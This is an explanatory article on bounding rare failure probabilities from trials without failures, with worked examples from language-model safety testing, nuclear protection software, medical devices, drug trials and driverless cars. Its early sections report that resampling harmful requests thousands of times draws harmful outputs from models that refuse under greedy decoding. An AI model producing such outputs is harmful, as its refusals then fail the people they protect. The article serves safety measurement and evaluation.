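# Bounding rare failure probabilities of stochastic AI models from sampled trials

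## What does a run of trials without a failure show?

Some systems fail rarely and at random. A routine operation might injure one patient in several thousand, and a program that uses random numbers might handle the same request correctly for weeks before mishandling it. Measuring how often such a system fails requires running it many times and counting the failures. If there are none, the true failure rate may be zero, or it may be too small for the test to have detected. Engineers and medical researchers have for decades used statistical methods, some older than the electronic computer, to work out how large the rate could still be. These methods are now also useful for language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, because they generate text by random draws and serve enormous numbers of requests.

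A run of trials without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so it never reaches zero. It is about 1% after 300 trials and about 0.01% after 30,000.

### How one prompt can fail once in 10,000 outputs

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure formally.

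For example, suppose a prompt asks for instructions that the model should refuse to give. The model assigns probability 0.001 to a first token that starts a compliant answer, and one in ten answers that start this way goes on to give the instructions. The probability of a harmful output is then 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. On average, the prompt yields 9,999 safe outputs for each harmful one, and the random draws alone determine which kind the model produces.

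Testers estimate the probability of failure from samples because an exact calculation would require adding up the probabilities of all the harmful outputs, and there are too many to do this. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different outputs of 100 tokens each. A *trial* is one use of the system under test. A *judge* (a person, a written rule or another model) labels each trial as failure or no failure. For a language model, a trial consists of one prompt and one sampled output.

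A single output per request can miss many of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse. With one output per request, generated by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, Phi-4 gave a harmful output to 1.0% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful output to 27.1% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 1.6% each with greedy decoding, and rose to 74.0% and 63.9% respectively with 10,000 samples.

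These percentages depend on an automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 on average, 63% of the requests would show at least one apparent failure in 10,000 outputs even if the model never failed. The judge's real error rate was probably well below that, at least on plain refusals, because for about 82% of the requests it flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 outputs. All the requests were harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

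### Per prompt, on average, and over many uses

People use "failure rate" for several different quantities, and a bound on one of them may tell nothing about another.

The *per-prompt failure probability*, q(x), is the chance that one sampled output to a fixed prompt x is a failure. This is what Angell and colleagues estimate for each request, and what Nazeri and colleagues set out to bound. The *average failure probability*, p, is the mean of q(x) over the prompts met in use, each weighted by how often it comes up. From p follows the *chance of at least one failure in N uses*, which for independent uses is

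1 − (1 − p)^N.

The distinction matters when comparing two hypothetical assistants. Assistant A fails with probability 0.0001 on every prompt. Assistant B receives 1,000 equally common prompts, never fails on 999 of them, and fails on the last one 10% of the time. Both have an average failure probability of 0.0001, and both have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses with random prompts. If a tester picks one prompt and samples it 10,000 times, A still has a 63% chance of failing at least once. For B, the tester will almost certainly pick a prompt that never fails, but would see about 1,000 failures on the one that does. Repeatedly sampling one prompt bounds q(x) for that prompt, but bounding p also requires randomly sampling prompts from real use.

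The expected number of failures, N × p, is close to the chance of at least one failure only when N × p is well below 1. Angell and colleagues describe a case of a million queries a day with a failure probability of one in a million, which gives an average of one harmful output a day. Their footnote treats this average as roughly the chance of a harmful output on a given day, but that chance is 63%, because some days have two or more failures and 37% have none.

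### The bound after a clean run

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, each with the same failure probability p. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Every number below depends on whether real trials are independent and representative, which is a large question of its own.

With n = 300, the probability of a clean run is 0.2% if p is 2%, 4.9% if p is 1%, 22% if p is 0.5%, and 74% if p is 0.1%. Three hundred clean trials are therefore strong evidence against a failure probability of 2% but very weak evidence against one of 0.1%.

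To turn this into a single number, the tester picks a small probability α, usually 0.05, and looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)^n = α, and hence p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the *upper confidence bound* at level 1 − α. For 300 trials without a failure, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.00994, or just under 1%. If the failure probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be less than 5%.

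Taking logarithms gives a shortcut for calculating the bound. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln α, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(α)/n. Since ln(0.05) is −2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. With α = 0.01, the 99% bound is about 4.6/n. The rule is conservative because it always slightly overestimates the exact bound, and the error shrinks quickly as n grows. At n = 20, the rule gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

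Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to physicians in their 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and the gall bladder in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, which by 3/n correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients. One of the papers had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing the appendix. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to make such a claim from a single series.

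To plan a test, engineers choose the failure probability they want to exclude and solve the equation for n. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as an established technique in mechanical and electrical engineering. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) calculates that software that flags machine-written text must process 2,995 documents without a false alarm to bring the 95% bound on its false-alarm probability below 0.001.

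| Failure probability to exclude | Clean trials needed at 95% | Clean trials needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

A zero-failure test is also hard to pass. A model with a true failure probability of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as a target of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it gets through 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure probability of about 1 in 58,000. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a rule that declares an event "practically" absent after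 enough consecutive trials without it. An event of probability 0.5% satisfies the rule in 22% of tests when the tolerance is 1%, while an event of probability 1% satisfies it in only 0.25% of tests when the tolerance is 0.5%. The rule errs heavily toward failing good systems, and a developer who sees one failure in 3,000 trials cannot conclude that the model misses the target.

### When the run contains a failure

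A single failure does not spoil a test; it raises the bound. The reasoning stays the same, except that the tester now asks for which p a result *as good as or better than* the observed one would have had probability α. With x failures in n trials, that means adding up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to x failures:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) = α.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. When x = 0, only the term (1 − p)^n remains, which gives the zero-failure bound. For larger x, a computer solves the equation. The method is named after Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

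When failures are rare, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 4.7/n after one failure in n trials, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. In 300 trials, one failure raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%. Excluding a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials if the plan tolerates one failure, and 2,995 if it tolerates none. The tester has to fix the plan beforehand, because extending a test in response to a failure changes the probabilities in the sum.

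The bound therefore falls slowly while trials produce no failures and jumps up at each failure. Nazeri and colleagues illustrate this with a single prompt at two temperature settings (temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens). They saw no harmful outputs at 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the interval jumped with each one. They list these jumps as a drawback of the method, along with the fact that the lower end of the interval stays at zero until the first failure. Neither drawback matters much to someone who needs only an upper bound.

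Comparing published bounds requires knowing whether each is one-sided or two-sided. The bounds above are one-sided, which means the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. Many papers, including that of Nazeri and colleagues, compute a two-sided interval, which has a lower and an upper end and divides α between them. After n trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Two teams can therefore correctly report the same 300 clean trials as "below 1.0%" and "below 1.2%", both at 95%.

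Even ten failures leave a wide range for the failure probability. Angell and colleagues consider an estimate of 0.001 from 10,000 samples, or ten harmful outputs. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.00048 to about 0.0018 (their footnote misprints the upper limit), so the upper limit is nearly four times the lower.

### Why the usual error bar fails near zero

Most reports of a measured rate use a different formula. They take the observed rate r = x/n and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors:

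r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r)/n).

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. When failures are rare, the count doesn't follow a bell curve, because it cannot fall below zero and most of its probability is on zero and one. After a run without failures, r is 0, the square root is 0, and the formula returns 0 ± 0. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, warned emergency physicians that the common approximations cannot handle this case. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) makes the same objection in AI testing, that the interval implies certainty merely because no event occurred.

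Things hardly improve when a few failures do turn up. The table compares one-sided 95% upper bounds for 300 trials.

| Failures in 300 trials | Observed rate | Upper bound, normal approximation | Upper bound, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.88% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 1.44% | 2.08% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 1.94% | 2.56% |

With one failure in 300 trials, the approximation gives an upper bound of 0.88%, which is too low because it is below the exact bound for 300 trials with no failures. The two-sided version gives a negative lower limit for one to three failures in 300 trials.

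An interval should be judged by its *coverage*, the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses, a test of 300 trials has no failures 74% of the time. The Wald interval then contains only zero, so it excludes the true failure rate. Its actual coverage is therefore about 26%, although its nominal coverage is 95%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the coverage of the Wald interval varies erratically, and that textbook rules for when it is safe to use "cannot be trusted". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, name several recent works that still recommend or use it for language models. They tested it on 80,000 simulated data sets, with 200 for each combination of 100 true success rates and four sizes from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions,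 the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value in 92.5% of cases. This small shortfall does not carry over to rare failures. They drew the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so hardly any of their simulated models failed as rarely as once in 1,000. For failure rates close to zero, the shortfall is about the size calculated above.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, does not help. It draws new data sets at random from the observed results and measures how much the average varies. From 300 passes it can draw only passes, so the interval again has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and advises against bootstrap intervals at that size. He also cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, so missing error bars may be more common than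 wrong ones.

Most of this work favours the Wilson interval, published in 1927, as the replacement. It computes the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of the observed rate used in the Wald formula, so it still has a positive width when no trial fails. Brown and colleagues recommend it for small samples, along with a Bayesian interval. Bowyer and colleagues make much the same recommendation and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adopts the Wilson interval for tests of agents that operate a computer, where there may be only a few runs per task.

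The case for the Wilson method is weaker when setting a safety ceiling. Its coverage is close to 95% on average but can dip below that. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a low of 89% in an extreme case with 11 observations, while Clopper-Pearson stayed at or above 95% in almost all cases. The dip matters most for a one-sided bound after a run with no failures, where Wilson gives about 2.7/n instead of 3/n. For 300 trials, the Wilson bound is 0.89%, but a model with a true failure probability of 0.9% would pass all 300 in 6.6% of tests, so the bound would be too low more than 5% of the time. That error is tolerable when comparing two models' scores, but a promise that the bound holds in *at least* 95% of tests requires the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which takes one line of arithmetic when there are no failures.

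### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the procedure rather than any single bound, which either holds or does not once its test is over. If many testers each ran a test of this kind and computed a bound, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true failure probability of the system tested, whatever that probability was.

The 95% confidence level means that the procedure is expected to give a wrong bound in at most 5% of tests. Readers tend to take it to mean that, after 300 clean trials, there is a 95% chance that the failure probability is below 1%. Mandap and colleagues explicitly rule out that reading for their own bound, and add that the bound does not predict a future without errors. The two readings can differ widely. Suppose a company runs 300 trials on each of 1,000 candidate models, of which 990 have a failure probability of 1.1% and 10 have one of 0.01%. About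 36 of the worse models and 10 of the better ones have no failures. The tester computes a bound of 0.99% for all 46, and it is wrong for nearly four in five of them. All the errors occur in clean runs, the results people are most inclined to trust, but the procedure still meets its guarantee because it was wrong in 36 of the 1,000 tests, fewer than the 50 it allows.

After a run without failures, the best-fitting estimate of the failure probability is zero, the observed rate, not the upper bound. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites reliability engineering work by Quigley and Revie, who found an estimate of zero inadequate for decisions that have to allow for risk. The true probability may lie anywhere from zero to the bound, or by chance above it.

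A probability statement about p itself requires a *prior*, a distribution that expresses how likely each value of p was before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data into a posterior distribution. The simplest prior is uniform, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the posterior is then Beta(1, n + 1), and 95% of it lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n + 1). For 300 trials, this Bayesian bound is 0.990%, and the confidence bound is 0.994%. Under this prior, p is therefore below 1% with a probability of 95%. The probability under this posterior that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2), here about 0.33%.

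The agreement comes from the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that other priors that can equally be called neutral give very different answers when no event has occurred. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight near 0 and near 1, lowers the 95% limit for 300 trials without a failure to about 0.64%. The uniform prior also gives a 50% chance, before any test, that the system fails more often than it works, which nobody believes of a drug or a model about to be released.

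Winkler and colleagues recommend using real prior knowledge. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, where the old agent had caused 15 in 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below five times the old one, lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. Both bounds use the same 167 patients, so the sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the assumption that the new agent resembles the old. Applying this method to a new version of a language model would require someone to defend the assumption that it resembles the previous version.

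Winkler and colleagues also object to treating an upper bound as the cautious choice in further calculations. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Their own best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, and put her chance at about 5%. A higher false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely, so using the upper bound was hardly cautious from a parent's point of view.

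### From a test to millions of uses

Even a low bound on the failure probability can allow many failures if the model is used often enough. Suppose a model passes 30,000 trials without a failure, 100 times as many as in the 300-trial test. The 95% bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If the model then serves 10 million requests like those in the test, the bound allows up to about 1,000 expected failures. Under the uniform prior, the expected number is about 333. A model that never fails would also pass every trial, so the test cannot distinguish these cases.

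The tester would need about 30 million clean trials to lower the ceiling to one expected failure in those 10 million uses. The same ratio of about three clean trials per use applies at any scale.

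## How do safety-critical industries bound rare failure rates?

A given number of trials without a failure gives the same bound on the failure rate whether each trial is a simulated reactor accident, a patient taking a new medicine or a mile driven. Industries differ in how low a failure rate they need to show, what they count as one trial, and whom they have to convince. The table gives one typical target from each of five practices.

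| Practice | Failure rate to exclude | One trial | Clean trials needed | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial safety functions | 1 in 10,000 | One demand on the function | 30,000 at 95% | A safety assessor |
| Nuclear protection software | 1 in 10,000 | One simulated plant accident | 46,000 at 99% | The nuclear regulator |
| Single-use devices | 1 in 20 | One device, used once | 59 at 95% | The manufacturer, then a regulator |
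| Medicines for long-term use | About 1 in 500 | One patient treated | 1,500 at 95% | The medicines regulator |
| Driverless cars | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | One mile driven | 275 million at 95% | Nobody formally |

### Industrial safety functions

A chemical plant may rely on a program to open a relief valve when a vessel overheats. Engineers call this a *safety function*, and call an event that requires it to act, such as the overheating, a *demand*. IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronics and software behind such functions, sorts them into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure rates. The standard measures dangerous failures per demand if a function rarely has to act, and per hour if it acts often or continuously. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in ten demands or in 100,000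 hours, according to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*.

For software that already has a service record, Annex D in Part 7 of the standard lists how much failure-free use would support each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table, shown here with the powers of ten written out.

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands, 95% / 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% / 99% |
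|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 / 460 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million / 460 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

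Each count comes from solving the rule of three, or its 99% counterpart of 4.6/n, for n. Daniels and Tudor's copy lists 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%, which must be a misprint for 4.6 million because it is lower than the 95% figure.

Annex D bases its counts on the strict end of each SIL range. For SIL 3, its count is 30,000 failure-free demands, which bring the 95% bound down to 1 in 10,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the loose end. A function qualifies for SIL 3 if it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 3,000 failure-free demands are enough to show that. The paper's counts are therefore a tenth of Annex D's, so 30,000 failure-free demands would support SIL 4 by its table but only SIL 3 by Annex D.

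Ladkin and Littlewood's version fits the definition of the levels better. A function that fails once in 2,000 demands belongs in SIL 3, but it would almost never get through 30,000 demands without a failure. A function therefore has to be far more reliable than SIL 3 requires before it has a fair chance of passing Annex D's SIL 3 test.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than twice the 46 million hours their table requires for 99% confidence, but a third of what Annex D's table requires for 95%. They reject the client's claim anyway, because nobody could show that the future inputs would match the logged ones.

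Converting a failure rate per demand into a rate per hour requires knowing how often demands arise. A relief valve that fails on one demand in 1,000 will fail about once in 1,000 years if it gets one demand a year, but about once in three years if it gets one a day. Some devices need both measures, such as Ladkin and Littlewood's example of a household fuse, which has to carry current continuously and break the circuit when the current is too high.

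Testing a system on a given number of demands usually takes much less time than testing it for the same number of operating hours, because a computer can simulate demands one after another. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) states that it takes 4.61 million tests without a failure to show a failure probability of one in a million at 99% confidence. His team at a British defence laboratory built an automated rig that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a single core would finish in four hours. If the target is one failure in a million hours, the same calculation requires 4.61 million hours of testing, or 526 years on one machine, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

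Running 1,000 copies at once would cut the 526 years to about six months, but only if an hour on each of 1,000 machines is as informative as 1,000 hours on one. Daniels and Tudor dispute this, because running a million copies for an hour each gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours. The same objection would apply to an AI agent that works on one task for days, if its developer had tested it only in many short sessions.

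An assessor decides whether the evidence for a safety function is good enough. Annex D is "informative", meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The standard assigns a failure rate to the whole safety function. It recommends methods for developing the software but does not require developers to demonstrate the software's contribution to that rate. Ladkin and Littlewood think demonstrating the software's reliability to an assessor should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately. They also consider the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. A third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), revises Annex D with new wording, explanations and examples. The vote on it is due to close on 13 November 2026.

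### Nuclear protection software

A reactor's protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and flows, and shuts the reactor down if they leave their safe ranges. Real events that require a shutdown are too rare to test with, so engineers simulate them. In *statistical testing*, they draw simulated accidents at random, with each kind as common as they expect it to be in the plant, and check how the system responds.

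Safety-critical software can have a failure probability even though it is meant to give the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that the uncertainty comes from the inputs. A fault causes a failure only on certain inputs, and nobody knows when one of them will next occur. The same is true of a language model's prompts, and randomly sampling its output adds a second source of uncertainty.

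Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, documented a full test of this kind. They tested the system that controls and protects one of the experimental water loops in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, where researchers expose materials and nuclear fuel to radiation. Their starting point was the reactor's existing risk assessment, which lists combinations of component failures that could cause an accident, with a probability for each. They then

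1. drew 10,000 accident scenarios from the 200 most important combinations, and chose details such as the severity of each failure at random;
2. used a physics simulator to calculate how the pressure, temperature and flow in the loop would change in each scenario;
3. converted these values into the electrical signals that the plant's sensors would have sent, and fed them to a test copy of the control system with the same software configuration as the one in the plant;
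4. recorded whether and when the system sent a shutdown signal.

The target was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The team chose 10,000 tests because, with a uniform prior, that many tests without a failure give a posterior mean of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. This is a weaker claim than a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the upper bound after these tests is about 3 in 10,000, and lowering it to the target would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

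Deciding what counted as a failure was harder than the arithmetic. In the first run of 10,000 tests, the system sent 27 shutdown signals late and 964 early. In one test it apparently failed to shut down, but the team could not reproduce this and attributed it to the test equipment. They removed artificial noise from the inputs, calibrated the equipment more accurately, measured its timing more precisely and repeated all 10,000 tests. The second run produced 45 late signals and 16 early ones. The team attributed these to small inaccuracies in the modules that convert between electrical signals and numbers, and showed that correcting for them would remove every anomaly. They therefore reported no failures.

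Counting the 45 late signals as failures would have raised the 95% upper bound from 0.03% to about 0.58%, nearly 60 times the target. The decision not to count them is defensible because the test allowed about half a second for a signal, while the shortest limit in the system's design requirements was 0.78 seconds. A signal that was late in the test could therefore still have been in time for the plant. But the testers found this explanation after seeing the results, and anyone relying on the bound has to accept it.

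The probability also applies only to the simulated accidents. These exclude large coolant leaks, for example, because such leaks develop too fast for the system to prevent the damage.

Chu and colleagues did this research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which at the time licensed digital systems on engineering criteria without a failure probability. British regulators have given statistical testing a larger role. The protection software of the Sizewell B power station was originally required to have a failure probability no higher than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, partly because the tests were not a statistically representative sample of real demands. A review of the plant's wider safety case found that 1 in 1,000 was low enough. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test on the scale of the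 roughly 46,000 demands needed to show 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

For the EPR, a newer reactor design, the developers EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 tests on the actual equipment and offered to look into running 50,000 on a simulator as a research project. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* states that the regulator still expected 50,000. At 99% confidence, 5,000 tests without a failure bound the failure probability at just under 1 in 1,000, and 50,000 bound it at just under 1 in 10,000. The regulator also wanted the tests to use the final version of the software, and treated them as only one part of the evidence, along with an analysis of the code and a check of the compiler.

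EDF's 2017 plan for the EPR at Hinkley Point C proposed 50,000 tests on the final software release for 99% confidence, as quoted in *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the University of Bristol's account of the influence of its own research.

Gough and Kuball (2014), in *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System*, describe a smaller British project, the replacement of an obsolete computer system at the Dungeness B power station. The most safety-relevant parts of the new software needed a failure rate below 1 in 100 demands. They passed 395 tests without a failure, which Gough and Kuball report as at least 98% confidence that the requirement was met. This agrees with the formula, because a system that failed on exactly 1 in 100 demands would pass all 395 tests with probability 0.99^395, or 1.9%.

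### Devices that work once

An airbag inflator or an emergency injector works only once, so manufacturers test a sample to judge the ones they sell. They usually state the requirement as a *reliability*, the share of devices that work, and a confidence level. "95/95" means 95% confidence that at least 95% of the devices work.

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 59 tests without a failure. This is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is no more than 0.05, since 0.95^58 is 0.0510 and 0.95^59 is 0.0485. The rule of three would give 60. If the plan allows one failure, the number of tests rises to 93.

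The requirement's 95% reliability and 95% confidence are separate choices, and the reliability figure is quite lenient. A product can pass 59 tests without a failure and still fail one customer in 20. That may be acceptable for a minor fault, but hardly for one that could kill. Manufacturers therefore tend to require higher reliability for more dangerous failures. Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 devices tested without a failure. In a 2020 draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed 99.999% reliability at 95% confidence for emergency injectors, such as those that treat severe allergic reactions. Showing this only by testing complete injectors would use up about 300,000 of them.

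The number 59 follows from the required reliability and confidence level and is not itself a legal requirement. The manufacturer chooses both levels according to the harm a failure could do, and must be able to justify the choice to the regulator. If all 59 devices come from one production batch, the bound applies only to that batch, just as repeatedly sampling one prompt bounds the failure probability for that prompt alone.

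### Medicines before approval

The size of a new medicine's clinical trials limits how rare a side effect can be ruled out before approval, because few people outside the trials have taken it by then. The main international guideline on the subject is *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1994), by the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation. It covers medicines for long-term use in conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the medicine in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

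The guideline applies the rule of three to the smallest of these groups. According to the guideline, if none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event within a year, there is reasonable assurance that the one-year risk is at most 3%. By the same rule, 600 patients without a given event would bound its six-month risk at 0.5%, and 1,500 would bound a short-term risk at 0.2%.

The separate groups are necessary because both the number of patients and the length of treatment matter. If a medicine damages the liver only after eight months, the only patients who count as trials for that side effect are those who took it for long enough. There may be just 100 of them, even if 1,500 patients took the medicine for four weeks.

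The rule also works best for events that almost never happen without the medicine, so that a single case would arouse suspicion. Some people in any large trial will have a heart attack anyway, so researchers have to compare the patients who took the medicine with a control group to find out whether it causes more heart attacks.

Regulators such as the FDA weigh the risks that trials found, and those they could not exclude, against a medicine's benefit, rather than requiring every medicine to meet the same failure rate. They can ask for larger trials if they suspect a particular harm, but they approve medicines knowing that the trials were too small to find the rarest side effects. In its 2009 guidance on liver injury, the FDA noted that most of the medicines withdrawn for this reason had caused death or a liver transplant in at most about 1 in 10,000 patients. If a medicine's risk were exactly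 1 in 10,000, there would be a 74% chance of no cases in trials with 3,000 patients. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports of side effects after approval, when many more people take the medicine.

### Driverless miles

Driverless cars are measured against human drivers, whose death rate per mile is low. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. If a driverless fleet covered that distance without a death, we could be 95% confident that its death rate was no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

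Bounding the rates of more frequent outcomes takes far fewer miles. By September 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had reported driving 127 million miles without a human driver. The last column of the table shows how many events human drivers would have had over that distance at the national rates Kalra and Paddock used.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed at 95% | Expected in 127 million miles |
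|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 1.4 |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 98 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 241 |

With about 100 injuries and more than 200 crashes expected, even a moderate difference from human drivers would be detectable. Waymo's cars have crashed, so its researchers compare crash rates with a human benchmark instead of using the zero-failure bound. After 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human benchmarks for the same cities. They worked for Waymo, but their comparison was peer-reviewed and published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

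It is still hard to tell whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. A fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 25% chance of covering 127 million miles without a death. Waymo's total grew by 31 million miles in the three months to September 2025. At that pace it would reach 275 million around the end of 2026, and it may already have done so if monthly mileage kept rising.

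Driving 275 million miles is enough only if no deaths occur. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. This death is a failure if we count every death in a crash that involves a driverless car, but not if we count only deaths that the driverless car caused. One failure raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. The human death rate used for comparison must follow the same definition and should come from similar roads.

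Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that driverless cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take billions of miles to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human one. Researchers use these figures as a benchmark, but US regulators have not required driverless cars to pass the 275-million-mile test before allowing them on the road.

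### What the practices share

Each of these bounds depends on a definition of the *demand*, or more generally the trial, and on a rule for what counts as a failure. Chu and colleagues could test a shutdown system because they had a time limit for the shutdown signal, and most of their difficulties came from applying that limit. For a language model, this rule is the judge's definition of a harmful output. Testers should settle this definition before the run, because relabelling a few dozen results can change the bound far more than running thousands of extra trials.

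A bound also needs a stated *exposure*, meaning the number of trials and the conditions they were run under. Examples are ten thousand simulated accidents, 100 patients treated for a year, and 127 million miles driven on the streets of certain cities. For an AI model, "ten thousand prompts" is incomplete unless the tester also states where the prompts came from and which settings the model used.

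The trials must also all come from the same version of the system. When engineers correct a fault, Littlewood recommends treating the corrected program as a new one and restarting the count, because the correction may have introduced a new fault and the earlier tests contain no information about how bad it might be.

Statistical models can combine the failures of successive versions to predict how reliable the latest one is, but Littlewood trusts them only for modest targets. He analysed one military-style command and control system in which testers had found 130 failures in 74,364 seconds of running time, yet the predicted average time to the next failure was only 1,054 seconds. Each further improvement took proportionally more testing.

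Driverless cars meet this condition least well. Their developers change the software as the cars accumulate miles, so a total of 127 million miles covers a series of versions. Developers of language models face the same problem whenever they update a model.

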